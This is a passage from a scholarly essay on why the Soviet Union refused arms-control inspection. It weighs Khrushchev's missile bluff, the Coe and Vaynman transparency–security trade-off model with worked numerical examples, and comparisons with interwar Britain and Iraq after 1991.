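The harm from Khrushchev's claims is easier to identify than the benefits. Fear of Soviet missiles helped the American armed forces get more money and gave Kennedy an issue in a very close election. Sergei Khrushchev calls the result a race in which "only America took part". The Soviet Union did not deploy large numbers of its light SS-11 missile until 1967, five years after the comparable American Minuteman. The campaign to hide Soviet inferiority had therefore helped widen the American lead. The claims also made American intelligence search harder, which led to the Powers flight and gave the first satellites their most urgent task.

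Sergei goes too far in placing most of the blame on American arms makers and in assuming that the CIA must have known the truth. CIA records show that about 30 analysts worked on the problem in 1960 and could not solve it. The missile gap also cannot account for the whole American build-up. The United States had begun Minuteman and the Polaris missile submarines before the 1960 campaign, and it kept building both after September 1961, when the American government knew the country was far ahead.

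## What inspectors would have exposed

American satellites exposed Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet long-range weapons in 1961. Foreign inspectors could have exposed it sooner by counting the weapons, and Americans would have learned that they had less to fear than they thought. Inspectors would also have found out where the weapons stood, which was a separate danger because the United States could then have targeted them.

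An inspection can reveal how many weapons a country has without revealing where they are, or the reverse. A signed declaration of the total gives a rival the number, but the rival still has to find the weapons. A visit to a single base exposes that base but not the total. Flights over the whole country, as Eisenhower proposed in 1955, would have revealed a good deal about both the number and the locations. Observers at a railway junction would have learned little about either.

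### The number

The argument for hiding the number has four premises:

1. The Soviet Union has far fewer long-range weapons than Americans believe.
2. Americans treat Moscow more carefully because they believe this.
3. Inspectors would find the true number, and Washington would trust their report.
4. Moscow would lose more by this than it would gain from the agreement the inspectors had come to check.

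For the years 1957 to 1961, the first premise is true and the third is hard to dispute. The fourth was easy to accept in Moscow, since hardly anyone expected much from the disarmament talks. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which has a mild form and a severe one.

In the mild form of this argument, Moscow stood to lose prestige and bargaining power, because a count could have refuted Khrushchev's claim that the two sides were roughly equal. In the severe form, the Americans would attack if inspection showed them they could do so safely. This assumes that fear of retaliation held them back, although they had not attacked in the late 1940s, when only they had atomic bombs. Soviet leaders still had reasons to fear an attack. Sergei Khrushchev writes that the surprise German attack of June 1941 still dominated thinking in the Kremlin in the early 1950s. When Americans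 elected General Eisenhower president, Sergei and his fellow students took it as a decision to fight.

The argument fails once the rival learns the number in some other way, as Washington did in September 1961.

### The locations

If Khrushchev had publicly admitted in 1960 that he had four ICBM pads, counting them would have revealed nothing new, but he would still have had a reason to keep inspectors away.

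That reason for refusing inspection holds only if the weapons are few and too exposed or too slow to survive an attack. The rival must also be able to destroy any pad it finds, but not have found them all yet. Finally, what inspectors see must reach the rival's military planners, which was likely if some of the inspectors were American. Under these conditions, every visit to a pad leaves the Soviet Union with fewer weapons it can count on for retaliation.

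The R-7 was vulnerable to attack because it stood in the open and took hours to fuel. The United States had hundreds of bombers that could attack it, but until the summer of 1961 American analysts had not identified the operational sites.

Inspection could have harmed the Soviet Union even if an American attack was unlikely. If both sides had known that the United States could destroy the Soviet ICBMs, an American president might have pressed harder over Berlin, and the Soviet leader might have had to give way.

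By counting the launch pads, inspectors would also have let an attacker know when he had found them all. Without that count, an attacker who had found four pads would have had to keep searching if Moscow had convinced him that there were a hundred. The bluff therefore protected the real pads as well as Khrushchev's reputation.

### Four pads and two hundred

A calculation with invented figures shows why inspection is so dangerous to a weak force. Suppose American planners send two weapons against each pad they have located, and each weapon has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it. Both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the attack destroys the pad with probability 0.96. If the results at different pads are independent, the chance of destroying all *n* located pads is 0.96ⁿ.

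| Soviet force | Chance of destroying every pad | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pads, all located | 85% | 0.16 |
| 4 pads, three located | 0% | 1.12 |
| 38 pads, all located | 21% | 1.5 |
| 200 pads, all located | 0.03% | 8 |

The Soviet Union had about four launchers in mid-1961 and 38 a year later. A large force can survive an attack even if its locations are known, but a force of four probably cannot. If 4 per cent of the located pads survived, a force of 200 would have eight missiles left, enough to destroy eight cities, while a force of four would probably have none.

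An American strike could not have destroyed every pad if even one remained unlocated, however well the Americans aimed. An inspector who found the fourth pad would therefore have raised the chance of complete success from zero to 85 per cent, far more than better bombs could have done.

The calculation assumes that the results are independent, but a faulty map could make every weapon miss at once. It also leaves out the Soviet bombers, submarines and several hundred medium-range missiles within reach of Western Europe, which an attacker would have had to deal with. A 15 per cent chance of losing a city would have deterred most presidents. A Soviet leader still had good reason to guard the last pad, but it does not follow that the United States was close to attacking.

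### Why Moscow turned down Open Skies

When Eisenhower made his offer in July 1955, the Soviet Union had no ICBMs to photograph, but American flights over its airfields could have revealed how few Bison bombers it had. Its nuclear stockpile was also small. Sergei Khrushchev puts it at 426 warheads in 1956 and says the American advantage was 10.8 to one, which would mean about 4,600 American warheads.

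According to Sergei Khrushchev, his father had nothing against the idea of Open Skies but refused it because he feared the flights would reveal "our most important secret", how much weaker the Soviet Union was. He thought the discovery might prompt a preventive strike. Sergei says his father opposed inspections in later years for the same reason.

Kokeyev and Androsov, the two Soviet foreign ministry officials, say the Soviet Union refused because inspectors would have learned locations that helped the United States aim its weapons. Since the Americans had several times as many atomic weapons, they argue, better aim would have made a disarming first strike possible. They cite Khrushchev's speech to the Supreme Soviet on 29 December 1955 for the rejection. The phrase "disarming first strike" may be their own, since it belongs to a later period of nuclear strategy.

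The two explanations are compatible, even though the official one concerned locations. A government can complain that aerial photographs would help an enemy aim, but it cannot object that they would show its weakness without revealing that weakness. Soviet speeches would therefore have stressed the locations even if the number worried Khrushchev more.

Sergei weakens this account by also writing that his father left Geneva convinced that Eisenhower had seen enough of war and would not seek another. He does not explain why Khrushchev would then fear a preventive strike. Khrushchev may have trusted Eisenhower but not his generals or the next president, or he may have thought that an easy victory would tempt even a peaceful man. Sergei's knowledge of the summit is also secondhand, since he heard about it from his father after it was over.

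Kokeyev and Androsov also mention the worry that inspections would become "a kind of foreign patronage". This worry was about pride and independence, and a strong country could have felt it too.

### "You will see what we have"

On 27 July 1961 Khrushchev discussed inspection with John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. The Soviet record is available in English from the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). Khrushchev had just read Kennedy's speech on Berlin and was furious. He said that missiles and hydrogen bombs would decide the next war, that the Soviet Union had enough of them, and that Kennedy would be the last American president if he started such a war.

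He then repeated the usual Soviet position that monitoring should not come before disarmament. If it did, he said, it would be "nothing other than intelligence". "You will see what we have", he said, and what the Americans concluded from it might give them "an impetus to abandon disarmament".

The conclusion is garbled in the English translation, where Khrushchev tells McCloy that the Americans might think "that you have less then you thought". This may be a slip for "we have less than you thought", in which case Khrushchev was conceding that inspectors might find the Soviet Union weaker than its reputation, and that the Americans would then see no need to bargain with it. Taken literally, the words would be another boast, meaning that the Americans would find their own position worse than they had supposed and would want to arm instead of disarm.

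The first reading fits the sentence better, because inspectors who saw Soviet weapons would learn about Soviet strength. The second is more consistent with Khrushchev's behaviour, since he had spent the morning threatening his guest. The Russian typescript, held in the state archive RGANI in Moscow, should settle the question. Until someone compares the two texts, the remark is good evidence that Khrushchev expected early inspection to change American behaviour, but poor evidence that he admitted to weakness. He did not say, on either reading, that the discovery would lead to an American attack.

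He was clearer about missile sites. He was ready to accept inspectors at railway junctions, highways, ports and airfields, but they "should not touch missiles and missile bases". As long as the United States kept bases on foreign territory, he would let nobody near Soviet missiles and launch pads, because missiles and nuclear weapons were now the Soviet Union's main weapons.

The refusal seems to reflect fear for particular weapons more than general secrecy. The secrecy rules covered airfields and railways as well as missile sites, yet Khrushchev was willing to open some of them and not others. Making inspection conditional on the closure of foreign bases also made military sense, since aircraft and missiles in Europe or Turkey could have reached Soviet targets sooner than those in America. But Moscow had wanted the bases closed for years, so the condition was useful in bargaining whether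 or not the launch pads were in danger.

The offer to open airfields is hard to reconcile with the explanation that Khrushchev was hiding weakness. American intelligence believed in 1961 that most Soviet power to hit the United States lay in bombers and submarines, so a leader hiding weakness should have protected his bombers as well. Khrushchev may have thought them less important. He told McCloy that aviation was retreating into history and that the recent air show at Tushino was possibly its swan song. Bombers can also leave an airfield when war threatens, whereas an R-7 pad cannot move. Even a strong state might refuse to show foreigners its best weapons.

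Khrushchev proposed to start disarmament with missiles, bombers and other means of delivering nuclear weapons. This would have greatly favored the Soviet Union, which was the weaker side and had much less to scrap.

By that day American satellites had already begun to find the missile sites that Khrushchev was closing to inspectors.

### What Khrushchev said in retirement

Nikita Khrushchev gives the plainest statement of the motive in *Khrushchev Remembers: The Last Testament* (Little, Brown, 1974, p. 536). He recalls that he and Marshal Georgy Zhukov, then the defence minister, agreed in principle to inspection of the border regions and to reconnaissance flights a certain distance inside the frontier. But he says they could not let Western inspectors travel all over the country, because the inspectors would have found that "we were in a relatively weak position", and this discovery might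 have encouraged the Americans and their allies to attack.

This is the severe form of the argument about the number, and Khrushchev does not mention aiming. Zhukov was defence minister from 1955 to 1957, before the Soviet Union had any ICBMs in service, so the passage directly supports Sergei's account of Open Skies but applies to the later refusals only by extension.

Khrushchev says that by his last years in office the country had enough weapons to destroy the main American cities, so there was "no longer any reason for us to resist" international control. He would have favoured inspection near the western frontiers and at all military bases, especially airfields. Inspectors in defence plants could have looked at finished weapons but not studied how they worked, because he did not want the country to stand before NATO "as naked as Adam". He still wanted to keep the ICBMs ready as a deterrent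 and hoped that a later agreement might cover them.

In retirement he still thought arms control inspection and military intelligence were basically the same thing, much as he had told McCloy. But he no longer considered this an objection, since each side would learn as much as the other. If his recollection is honest, spying was a sufficient reason to refuse inspection only while the Soviet Union was weak.

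Khrushchev did not have much faith in secrecy for its own sake. The size of the army was supposedly top secret, but the figures kept appearing in the foreign press. He once asked Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, Zhukov's successor, whether there was a spy in the General Staff. Malinovsky supposed that the enemy was using ordinary intelligence methods.

### How far to trust him

Khrushchev's memoirs openly defend his record. Edward Crankshaw, the British writer who introduced the 1974 volume, calls them an apologia and warns of evasions, distortions and "downright lies". He thinks their value lies in the state of mind they reveal. Khrushchev dictated them on tape between 1967 and 1971, often from memory, and his helpers removed some sensitive material before the transcripts reached the West. The passage on inspection makes him look good, because in it the country is weak when he takes over and safe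 when he leaves. He also used the passage to argue for the policy he had come to prefer.

Yet it would have been an embarrassing thing for Khrushchev to invent, since he had spent years telling the world that Soviet weakness was a myth. He was also willing to confess to some bluffs. In the same epilogue, he admits that his boast about a missile able to hit a fly in space was "just rhetoric" meant to make adversaries think twice.

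Sergei Khrushchev's account agrees with his father's but does not independently confirm it. Sergei was a student in 1955, got his information from his father, and later edited the fuller *Memoirs of Nikita Khrushchev* (2007).

Khrushchev's remarks to McCloy have a different problem, because anything he told an American envoy was part of a negotiation. The Soviet diplomat Arkady Shevchenko recalls, in an extract published by Time, that in 1960 Khrushchev called disarmament a "seductive slogan" and admitted with a grin that he expected neither side to disarm completely. He therefore risked little by promising to admit inspectors everywhere once the armies had been disbanded. His refusal to open the missile sites is harder to dismiss as propaganda, because he made it in private and it could not win him public approval.

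Western scholars of the time had even less evidence. In *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the US disarmament agency, Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965) treated Soviet speeches and proposals as "manifest" policy that gave only clues to the underlying motives. They noted that scholars of American policy could later interview the people involved, while students of Soviet policy had to rely on circumstantial evidence. The memoirs and the McCloy record have since provided some of the missing testimony.

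The sources cited here include no minute of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, in which Soviet leaders told one another that they had to refuse inspection because they were weak. Such a minute would be better evidence. The McCloy record comes from the archives, through the historian Sergey Radchenko, but it shows what Khrushchev told an adversary. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali used Politburo and Soviet intelligence papers for their history of Khrushchev's foreign policy. According to a review in the History News Network (2006), they found that his threats failed and spurred a large American military build-up. This confirms that the bluff backfired but does not show why he refused inspectors.

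The evidence that fear of exposure led the Soviets to refuse inspection consists of Khrushchev's recollections, his son's, the record of a private talk that contains a garbled sentence, and the accounts of two officials writing in 1990. These sources agree fairly well, and the state of the Soviet forces gave Khrushchev good reason to fear exposure. It was therefore probably a motive in the years before 1961, but the evidence doesn't establish how much it mattered compared with the habit of secrecy.

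### An American attempt to hide the locations

American diplomats attributed the refusals to secrecy. On 25 July 1962 the ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, asked Khrushchev why the Soviets had not seriously considered the American zonal inspection plan. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the conversation, Thompson called the plan a serious effort to meet the Soviet "preoccupation with secrecy". He also reported that Khrushchev kept bringing up the U-2.

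Under the plan, each country would have divided its territory into zones and declared how many weapons it had in each. The other side would then have picked a few zones to inspect, and more as disarmament went on. A country would have had to reveal the exact locations of its weapons only in the zones picked.

The plan would have reduced the risk of exposing the locations, at least at first, but Moscow would have had to declare its numbers at the outset. In 1960 that would have ended the bluff before any inspectors arrived. By July 1962 the Americans already had a good idea of the number, so a declaration would have done Khrushchev much less harm, but he still did not accept the plan.

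## Why weakness can make inspection too dangerous to accept

Long before the zonal plan, US officials knew that inspection could expose more than intended on both sides. A 1951 CIA estimate warned that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal things but would also increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US".

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) quote that estimate in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They use the term "transparency–security trade-off" for the problem that monitoring able to prove compliance may also expose facts that help an enemy. They use a bargaining model to work out when this trade-off leaves no inspection scheme that both sides can accept. In the model, a state may have to refuse inspectors even if it would gladly comply with the agreement.

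### The bargain

In each period, state A, which can monitor, and state B, which can arm, are dividing something worth 1. A either makes B an offer or starts a conflict. The conflict can be a war, sanctions or an arms build-up by A, since all of these are costly attempts to keep B from gaining power. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can still pay to try to arm. Everyone notices a successful attempt, but A may miss a failed one.

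Under an arms control deal, B does not arm, and A gives B a larger share in return. If A catches B trying to arm, the deal ends.

The table simplifies Coe and Vaynman's notation. The numbers are invented for a worked example and do not come from their article.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of 1 received next period | 0.9 |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt to arm | 0.2 |
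| λ | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.3 |
| τ₀, τ₁ | Chance that A detects a failed attempt, without and with inspectors | To be worked out |
| a₀, b₀ | Value of a conflict to A and to B if B has kept inspectors out | 5 and 3 |
| a₁, b₁ | The same if B has let inspectors in | 5.5 and 2.8 to begin with |
| a₂, b₂ | The same once B has armed | 1 and 7 |

The total to be divided is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 10. A conflict while B is closed destroys 2 of this and leaves 8 for the two states to share.

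Without a deal, B will try to arm, because an attempt costs 0.2 and brings an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.3 × (7 − 3) = 1.08. Even if A conceded nothing, B could get 4.57 by trying every period until it succeeded, and A wants at least the 5 it can get by fighting now. These add up to 9.57, but the cost of B's attempts would leave only 9.46 to share. A foresees this shortfall and starts a conflict at once, which leaves A with 5 and B with 3.

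B keeps inspectors out in this case too, although A already knows that B intends to arm. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* explains that B does so because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to conceal its intentions.

### A deal without inspectors

Let x and y be what A and B get without a deal, here 5 and 3, and let S be what a deal would save them, here 10 − 5 − 3 = 2. A deal that relies only on A's own spies and satellites is possible if, and only if,

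δ × (λ + τ₀ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ δ × λ × (b₂ − y) − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is its expected gain from arming minus the cost of the attempt. The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating. A can use S to reward B for good behaviour, and B loses that reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, because everyone then sees it, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

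In the example, the temptation is 0.27 × 4 − 0.2 = 0.88. The expected loss is 1.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × τ₀), where τ₀ is the share of failed attempts that A can catch from outside. The loss equals the temptation when τ₀ is about 0.27, so A doesn't need inspectors if it can catch at least that share.

### A deal with inspectors

If A can catch only 15 per cent of failed attempts, B has to let inspectors in. They improve detection, but they may also improve A's prospects in a conflict, and then the deal has to meet two conditions. One makes sure that B would not cheat in secret:

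δ × (λ + τ₁ × (1 − λ)) × (1/(1 − δ) − a₁ − b₁) ≥ δ × λ × (b₂ − b₁) − k

This is the earlier condition with a₁ and b₁ in place of x and y, because A would now punish cheating by attacking, using what it had learned from the inspectors. If a₁ is no higher than x, A has no reason to attack, and x and y stay in the formula. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement.

The other condition is the security requirement:

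1 + δ × a₁ − k + δ × (λ × b₂ + (1 − λ) × y) ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A can get a₁ by openly breaking the deal and attacking while it has the inspectors' information. B can openly break the deal by expelling the inspectors and then trying to arm. The deal has to give each state at least as much as it could get by breaking it, and the inequality shows whether there is enough to give both states that much.

In the example, expelling the inspectors and arming is worth about 3.98 to B at the start of the next period. That leaves at most 6.02 for A, so a deal becomes impossible once inspection raises the value to A of attacking above about 6.0.

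| Conflict values for A and B after inspection | Detection chance needed | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 and 2.8 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 6.0 and 2.8 | 0.81 | Only just |
| 6.5 and 2.8 | No chance is high enough | No |

The more militarily useful information inspectors reveal, the better they must be at catching cheats, because a deal then saves less compared with A's option of attacking. At 6.5, even perfect detection does not help. Even if B sincerely intends to disarm and A to leave B alone, B knows that A would gain by attacking once the inspectors had reported.

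If inspection had no effect on the conflict values, some deal would always be possible, because B could let A look wherever it liked until A was satisfied. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states fail to limit their arms. States could remove that fear by allowing enough inspection, so something else must make them unwilling to allow it.

Better satellites could make a deal possible without inspectors if they raised A's own detection chance from 15 to 30 per cent, even when B would have to refuse inspectors with A's conflict value at 6.5. But satellites find targets as well as violations. If they changed the closed conflict values from 5 and 3 to 5.5 and 2.8, A would need to detect 44 per cent of failed attempts instead of 27, and if they raised A's value to 6.5, no deal would be possible. B cannot expel a satellite, however, so refusing an agreement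 would not restore its secrecy.

### What weakness changes

In the model, weakness matters mainly because it makes A's conflict value rise sharply when inspectors arrive. As the calculation about missile pads showed, finding the last pad matters enormously to an attacker if there are four pads and hardly at all if there are 200. A state with 200 pads might therefore be at 5.5 in the table, where it could tolerate inspection, while a state with four might be at 6.5, where the same inspection would be ruinous.

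Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier for a state that controls its press and lets its army run the relevant sites, because each visit reveals things besides the weapons that its rival did not know. An inspector at a Soviet base might have learned something as basic as the true position of a road, while one at an American base would have learned only a little more than trade journals had published. Decades of secrecy had therefore made inspection more dangerous for Moscow than the weapons alone would have. This is one reason it is hard to separate secrecy from hidden military weakness as explanations for the refusals.

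The appendix also covers a version in which both states can arm and monitor each other. The results are similar, and a trade-off that is too severe for either state can rule out an agreement.

The model fits Khrushchev's problem of inspectors revealing where his weapons were better than his problem of them revealing how few he had. Both states know every value in the first table from the start, and A is unsure only whether B is trying to arm, so B cannot bluff about its strength. That assumption is reasonable for weapon locations, since both sides can foresee how much revealing them would help an attacker. But it leaves out the discovery Khrushchev said he feared, that the Soviet Union had far fewer weapons than Americans believed.

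### Why silence did not give Moscow away

Coe and Vaynman assume that inspection can only hurt the inspected state, because a state would already have revealed any fact that helped it. But if strong states always reveal their strength, a state that reveals nothing must be weak, so it is unclear how secrecy could hide a small number of weapons. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a similar argument in 1981 about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. Buyers assume the worst of a seller who offers no proof, so every seller except the worst has a reason to offer it.

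Suppose a state has 4, 40 or 200 missiles and its rival thinks each number equally likely. Inspectors can prove the true number without otherwise harming the state. If a state would refuse them whatever its number, the rival assumes the average, about 81. A state with 200 missiles therefore does better by inviting inspectors. The rival then knows that any state still refusing has 4 or 40, an average of 22, so a state with 40 invites them as well. Only a state with 4 still refuses, so the rival can infer its number from the refusal.

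Washington did not recognize Khrushchev's weakness until September 1961, although by this reasoning his refusal of inspectors should have revealed it at once. The delay was partly because inspectors would also have learned where the missiles were, which gave even a stronger state a reason to refuse. Suppose a state gains one point for every missile its rival believes it has, and loses 30 points if it admits inspectors. A state with 200 missiles still does better by admitting them, since it keeps 170 points. A state with 40 would keep only 10, but it gets 22 by refusing, because its rival cannot distinguish it from a state with 4 and assumes the average of the two. If admitting inspectors loses a state 130 points, even the state with 200 does better by refusing, so a refusal reveals nothing about strength.

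A large force loses less when an enemy finds it, so the strongest state would have the least reason to keep its strength secret. American analysts might therefore have concluded that a country with hundreds of secure missiles would have found some way to show them, and that the Soviet Union probably did not have hundreds.

Refusing inspection suggests weakness only if the rival believes that a strong state in the same position would have agreed. The breadth of Soviet secrecy made that hard to believe. The Soviet government had hidden house numbers in Moscow and closed a strip of sable farms beside Lake Baikal. In the early 1930s it had concealed fast-growing military spending. Since it hid harmless facts and signs of strength as well as signs of weakness, a rival could not tell which of these a closed missile site concealed. The officials who falsified tourist maps therefore helped make Khrushchev's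 bluff possible, though probably without intending to.

### Bluffing strength and feigning weakness

Strong states sometimes hide their strength, which weakens the argument further. Coe and Vaynman cite political scientist Branislav Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010), which shows that a state may hide its strength even at the risk of war, because an opponent who learned of it would take effective countermeasures. For example, a hidden air force is more effective on the first day of a war if the enemy has not built defences against it.

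Khrushchev feigned strength rather than weakness. A state that does this hopes to deter an attack or get better terms before any fighting starts. The bluff may instead provoke the rival into arming, as Khrushchev's missile claims did in America. Feigning weakness helps mainly if war comes, and it risks encouraging the rival to demand more, or attack, because it expects to win easily.

Inspectors would expose a state that was feigning weakness or one that was bluffing about its strength, so outsiders can't tell from a refusal which it is doing. A government's public statements are a better guide, since a state feigning weakness understates its forces and a bluffing one boasts about them. But a government that boasts may also be telling the truth, as many American officials thought Khrushchev was.

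### Britain's empty cupboard

Interwar Britain is a useful comparison with the Soviet Union because it was a parliamentary democracy with nothing like the Soviet system of secret departments, and because its ministers wrote down why they disliked inspection. Historians of Khrushchev's refusals have had to rely mostly on recollections.

In 1932 the Admiralty warned the Cabinet that inspectors might reveal how far Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. Some were at "a dangerously low level", which the Admiralty thought acceptable only as long as other countries did not find out. A year later the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, told a Cabinet committee about the "bareness of the cupboard".

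Britain especially wanted to hide its military weakness from France, which it had promised to help if Germany attacked, under the Locarno treaty of 1925. The committee's minutes record the argument that permanent inspection would show the French that this promise was "of no use at all". France insisted on inspection because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained militarily inferior.

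These papers, which Coe and Vaynman quote at length, are good evidence that a government that isn't habitually secretive can still refuse inspection in order to hide weakness. They fit the model less well. In the model, B stays closed because A would exploit what it learned by attacking or arming, but the British passages about Locarno concern an ally's trust. The British were protecting a reputation, as Khrushchev was when he claimed to be producing missiles like sausages. American officials worried that inspection would show Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines, which is closer to the model.

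The same governments did agree to limit large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties, which had no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the Admiralty considered that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because conscription could enlarge an army quickly and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. The governments made no agreement on armies or air forces. The model predicts this pattern if outside observation was good enough for ships but not for soldiers or aircraft.

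Coe and Vaynman found little support in the conference transcripts and internal papers for another possible explanation, that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Delegates discussed the distinction, but each country argued that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

A more serious doubt is whether inspectors could have verified limits on armies at all. Coe and Vaynman think they could have, because British and French officials believed that the Allied inspectors in Germany in the 1920s had succeeded. Keiger (2006) judges those inspectors much less favorably. They had no independent intelligence, which let the Germans defy them, and the system lasted barely seven years. If he is right, talks on land forces might have failed even if Britain had had no military weakness to hide.

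### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Economic sanctions would be lifted only if Iraq cooperated with inspectors, most of them from the new body UNSCOM. Iraq secretly destroyed most of these weapons but continued to obstruct the inspectors. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end weapons programmes that were no longer running.

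Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction to the trade-off. Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon before the war and still had the scientists, so it could have gained a lot by cheating. American intelligence had missed much of the earlier work, so a deal without inspectors was not enough. Inspectors with full access could have settled the matter, but the United States was also helping Iraqi opponents who wanted to overthrow President Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

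The sites that mattered most for verification were also the ones Saddam depended on for his safety. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, and he lived in them. The security organisation that hid the weapons programmes also guarded him. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites. In recordings that American-led forces captured in 2003, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

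This is strong evidence that the trade-off mattered, but not that it mattered throughout. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter on Iraq that also draws on the captured records, traces most of the concealment before 1996 to a different fear. Iraqi leaders thought each new admission would anger Washington and make it harder for friendlier governments at the UN to defend Iraq, so they tried to admit only what the inspectors already knew. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received not even "a piece of bread" in return.

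Events tested this reading in August 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began to talk. Iraq then had little to gain by hiding what he knew. Within two weeks, officials had packed documents, computer disks and leftover equipment into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's farm, and given the inspectors a hint. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Iraq had really been trying to disclose what it had hidden, but at the time the episode convinced Western governments that Iraq was skilled at deception.

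UNSCOM then began to investigate how Iraq had concealed so much, and asked more often to see military sites and palaces. Coe and Vaynman's explanation fits better from this point. *Sanctions with Inspectors* also accepts that demands that affected Saddam's security became an obstacle later in the decade, especially after 1998. By then, however, Iraq had another reason to stop cooperating. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that Washington should lift sanctions if Iraq complied on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that the choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them.

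Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have accepted them, however intrusive, and there would have been no war. Albright's statement makes this doubtful. In their model, A rewards B for keeping the deal, and B cooperates because it would lose the reward by cheating. If Washington was not going to lift the sanctions, Iraq had no reward to lose, even if inspections posed no danger to the regime.

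The Iraqi government was also less united than B in the model. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes leaders who could not end the sanctions either by revealing more or by continuing to deny, and who had trouble controlling their subordinates. Officials hesitated to disclose information even with permission, because they feared Saddam's reaction. Some of what looked like a decision to obstruct may have been officials protecting themselves.

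After his capture, Saddam himself gave another reason, the threat from Iran. The National Security Archive (2009) obtained the FBI's notes of his interrogation. According to The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*, he said on 11 June 2004 that this threat was the main reason he had not let the inspectors return. Fox News quotes him as saying that they would have shown the Iranians "where to inflict maximum damage to Iraq". He was talking about targets, so this is the same trade-off, with Iran as the enemy who benefits. Scholars have often taken his fear of Iran to mean that he wanted Tehran to believe he still had forbidden weapons, but Coe and Vaynman say no evidence corroborates that theory. Saddam was a prisoner defending his record to his captors, so his account may be self-serving.

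Iraq shows that inferring hidden weapons from a government's silence can be badly wrong. According to a former participant's account in The Foreign Service Journal (2010), American analysts came to assume that Baghdad deceived inspectors because it had weapons to hide. Saddam knew there were none, and the same journal reports that he felt the Americans must know it too. He therefore saw less need to prove it than he should have.

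### How far the cases go

Coe and Vaynman chose Iraq, the interwar conferences and the Cold War because they differ in period, weapons and type of government. They point out that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, and infer that the trade-off explains a substantial part of all failures to control arms. But the share of spending doesn't show how many negotiations failed because of the trade-off, since a few very expensive rivalries could produce the 40 per cent while arms control failed for other reasons in most smaller ones.

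The severity of the trade-off is also hard to measure without looking at the outcome. Coe and Vaynman rely largely on officials' statements during the talks about the risks of inspection. An official who opposes an agreement for some other reason can always say that inspectors would see too much, and when Soviet officers said this, no civilian could check. A better test would establish the military danger independently, before the talks began, and then look for governments that accepted inspectors despite having a lot to lose. The Cold War comes closest to allowing this, because the same two governments negotiated for decades while the balance of forces and the quality of satellites changed.

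## Which explanation fits the changes over time

Between 1928 and 1987 the Soviet Union went from military inferiority to rough equality with the United States, and for about four years it pretended to be stronger than it was. Fear of exposing weakness should have faded as a reason for refusing inspection after the autumn of 1961, when Washington realized the Soviets had been exaggerating their strength, and faded further once the two countries were roughly equal. Institutional secrecy should have remained a reason until new leaders changed the rules.

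| Period | Military balance | Was a bluff running? | Inspection Moscow offered or accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | Behind the West in modern weapons | No | International inspection on suspicion of a breach |
| 1946–49 | No atomic bomb until August 1949 | Hardly | Inspectors at atomic plants, once the American bombs were gone |
| 1957–61 | Far behind in long-range weapons | Yes | Three test-ban inspections a year, none at missile bases |
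| Late 1961–63 | Still behind | No, Washington had exposed it | None in spring 1962, then two or three test-ban inspections a year |
| 1970s | Parity | No | Satellites for missiles, and test-ban inspections that the host could refuse |
| 1985–87 | Parity | No | Inspections of troops, missile bases and a missile factory |

Neither explanation fits every row. Fear of exposing military weakness best explains what Moscow kept closed before 1961, and secrecy best explains why it continued to refuse inspection for so long afterwards.

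### The offer of 1928

In February 1928 Soviet diplomats circulated a draft convention on complete disarmament. Kokeyev and Androsov describe the draft's International Permanent Verification Commission, which would have supervised control bodies in every country and made decisions that bound all parties. Legislatures and workers' organisations would have supplied the members, and owners of arms factories could not have served. After the other governments rejected this draft, Moscow submitted its March treaty on partial cuts, which added on-site inspection and permanent workers' control in factories that were winding down arms production.

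Both explanations predict that Moscow would refuse inspection in 1928. Soviet forces were short of modern weapons, state enterprises already had secret departments, and the Politburo had adopted its need-to-know rule the year before. Moscow offered to accept inspection anyway, but it risked little because the treaty was likely to fail. In those years it also proposed checking armaments through "budget control," yet from 1930 it falsified its own military budget.

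The offer counts against the idea that communist doctrine made foreign inspectors unthinkable. But it was made when locations mattered less, because an enemy who knew the position of every Soviet barracks in 1928 could not have destroyed the army within hours.

### Catching up, 1946–49

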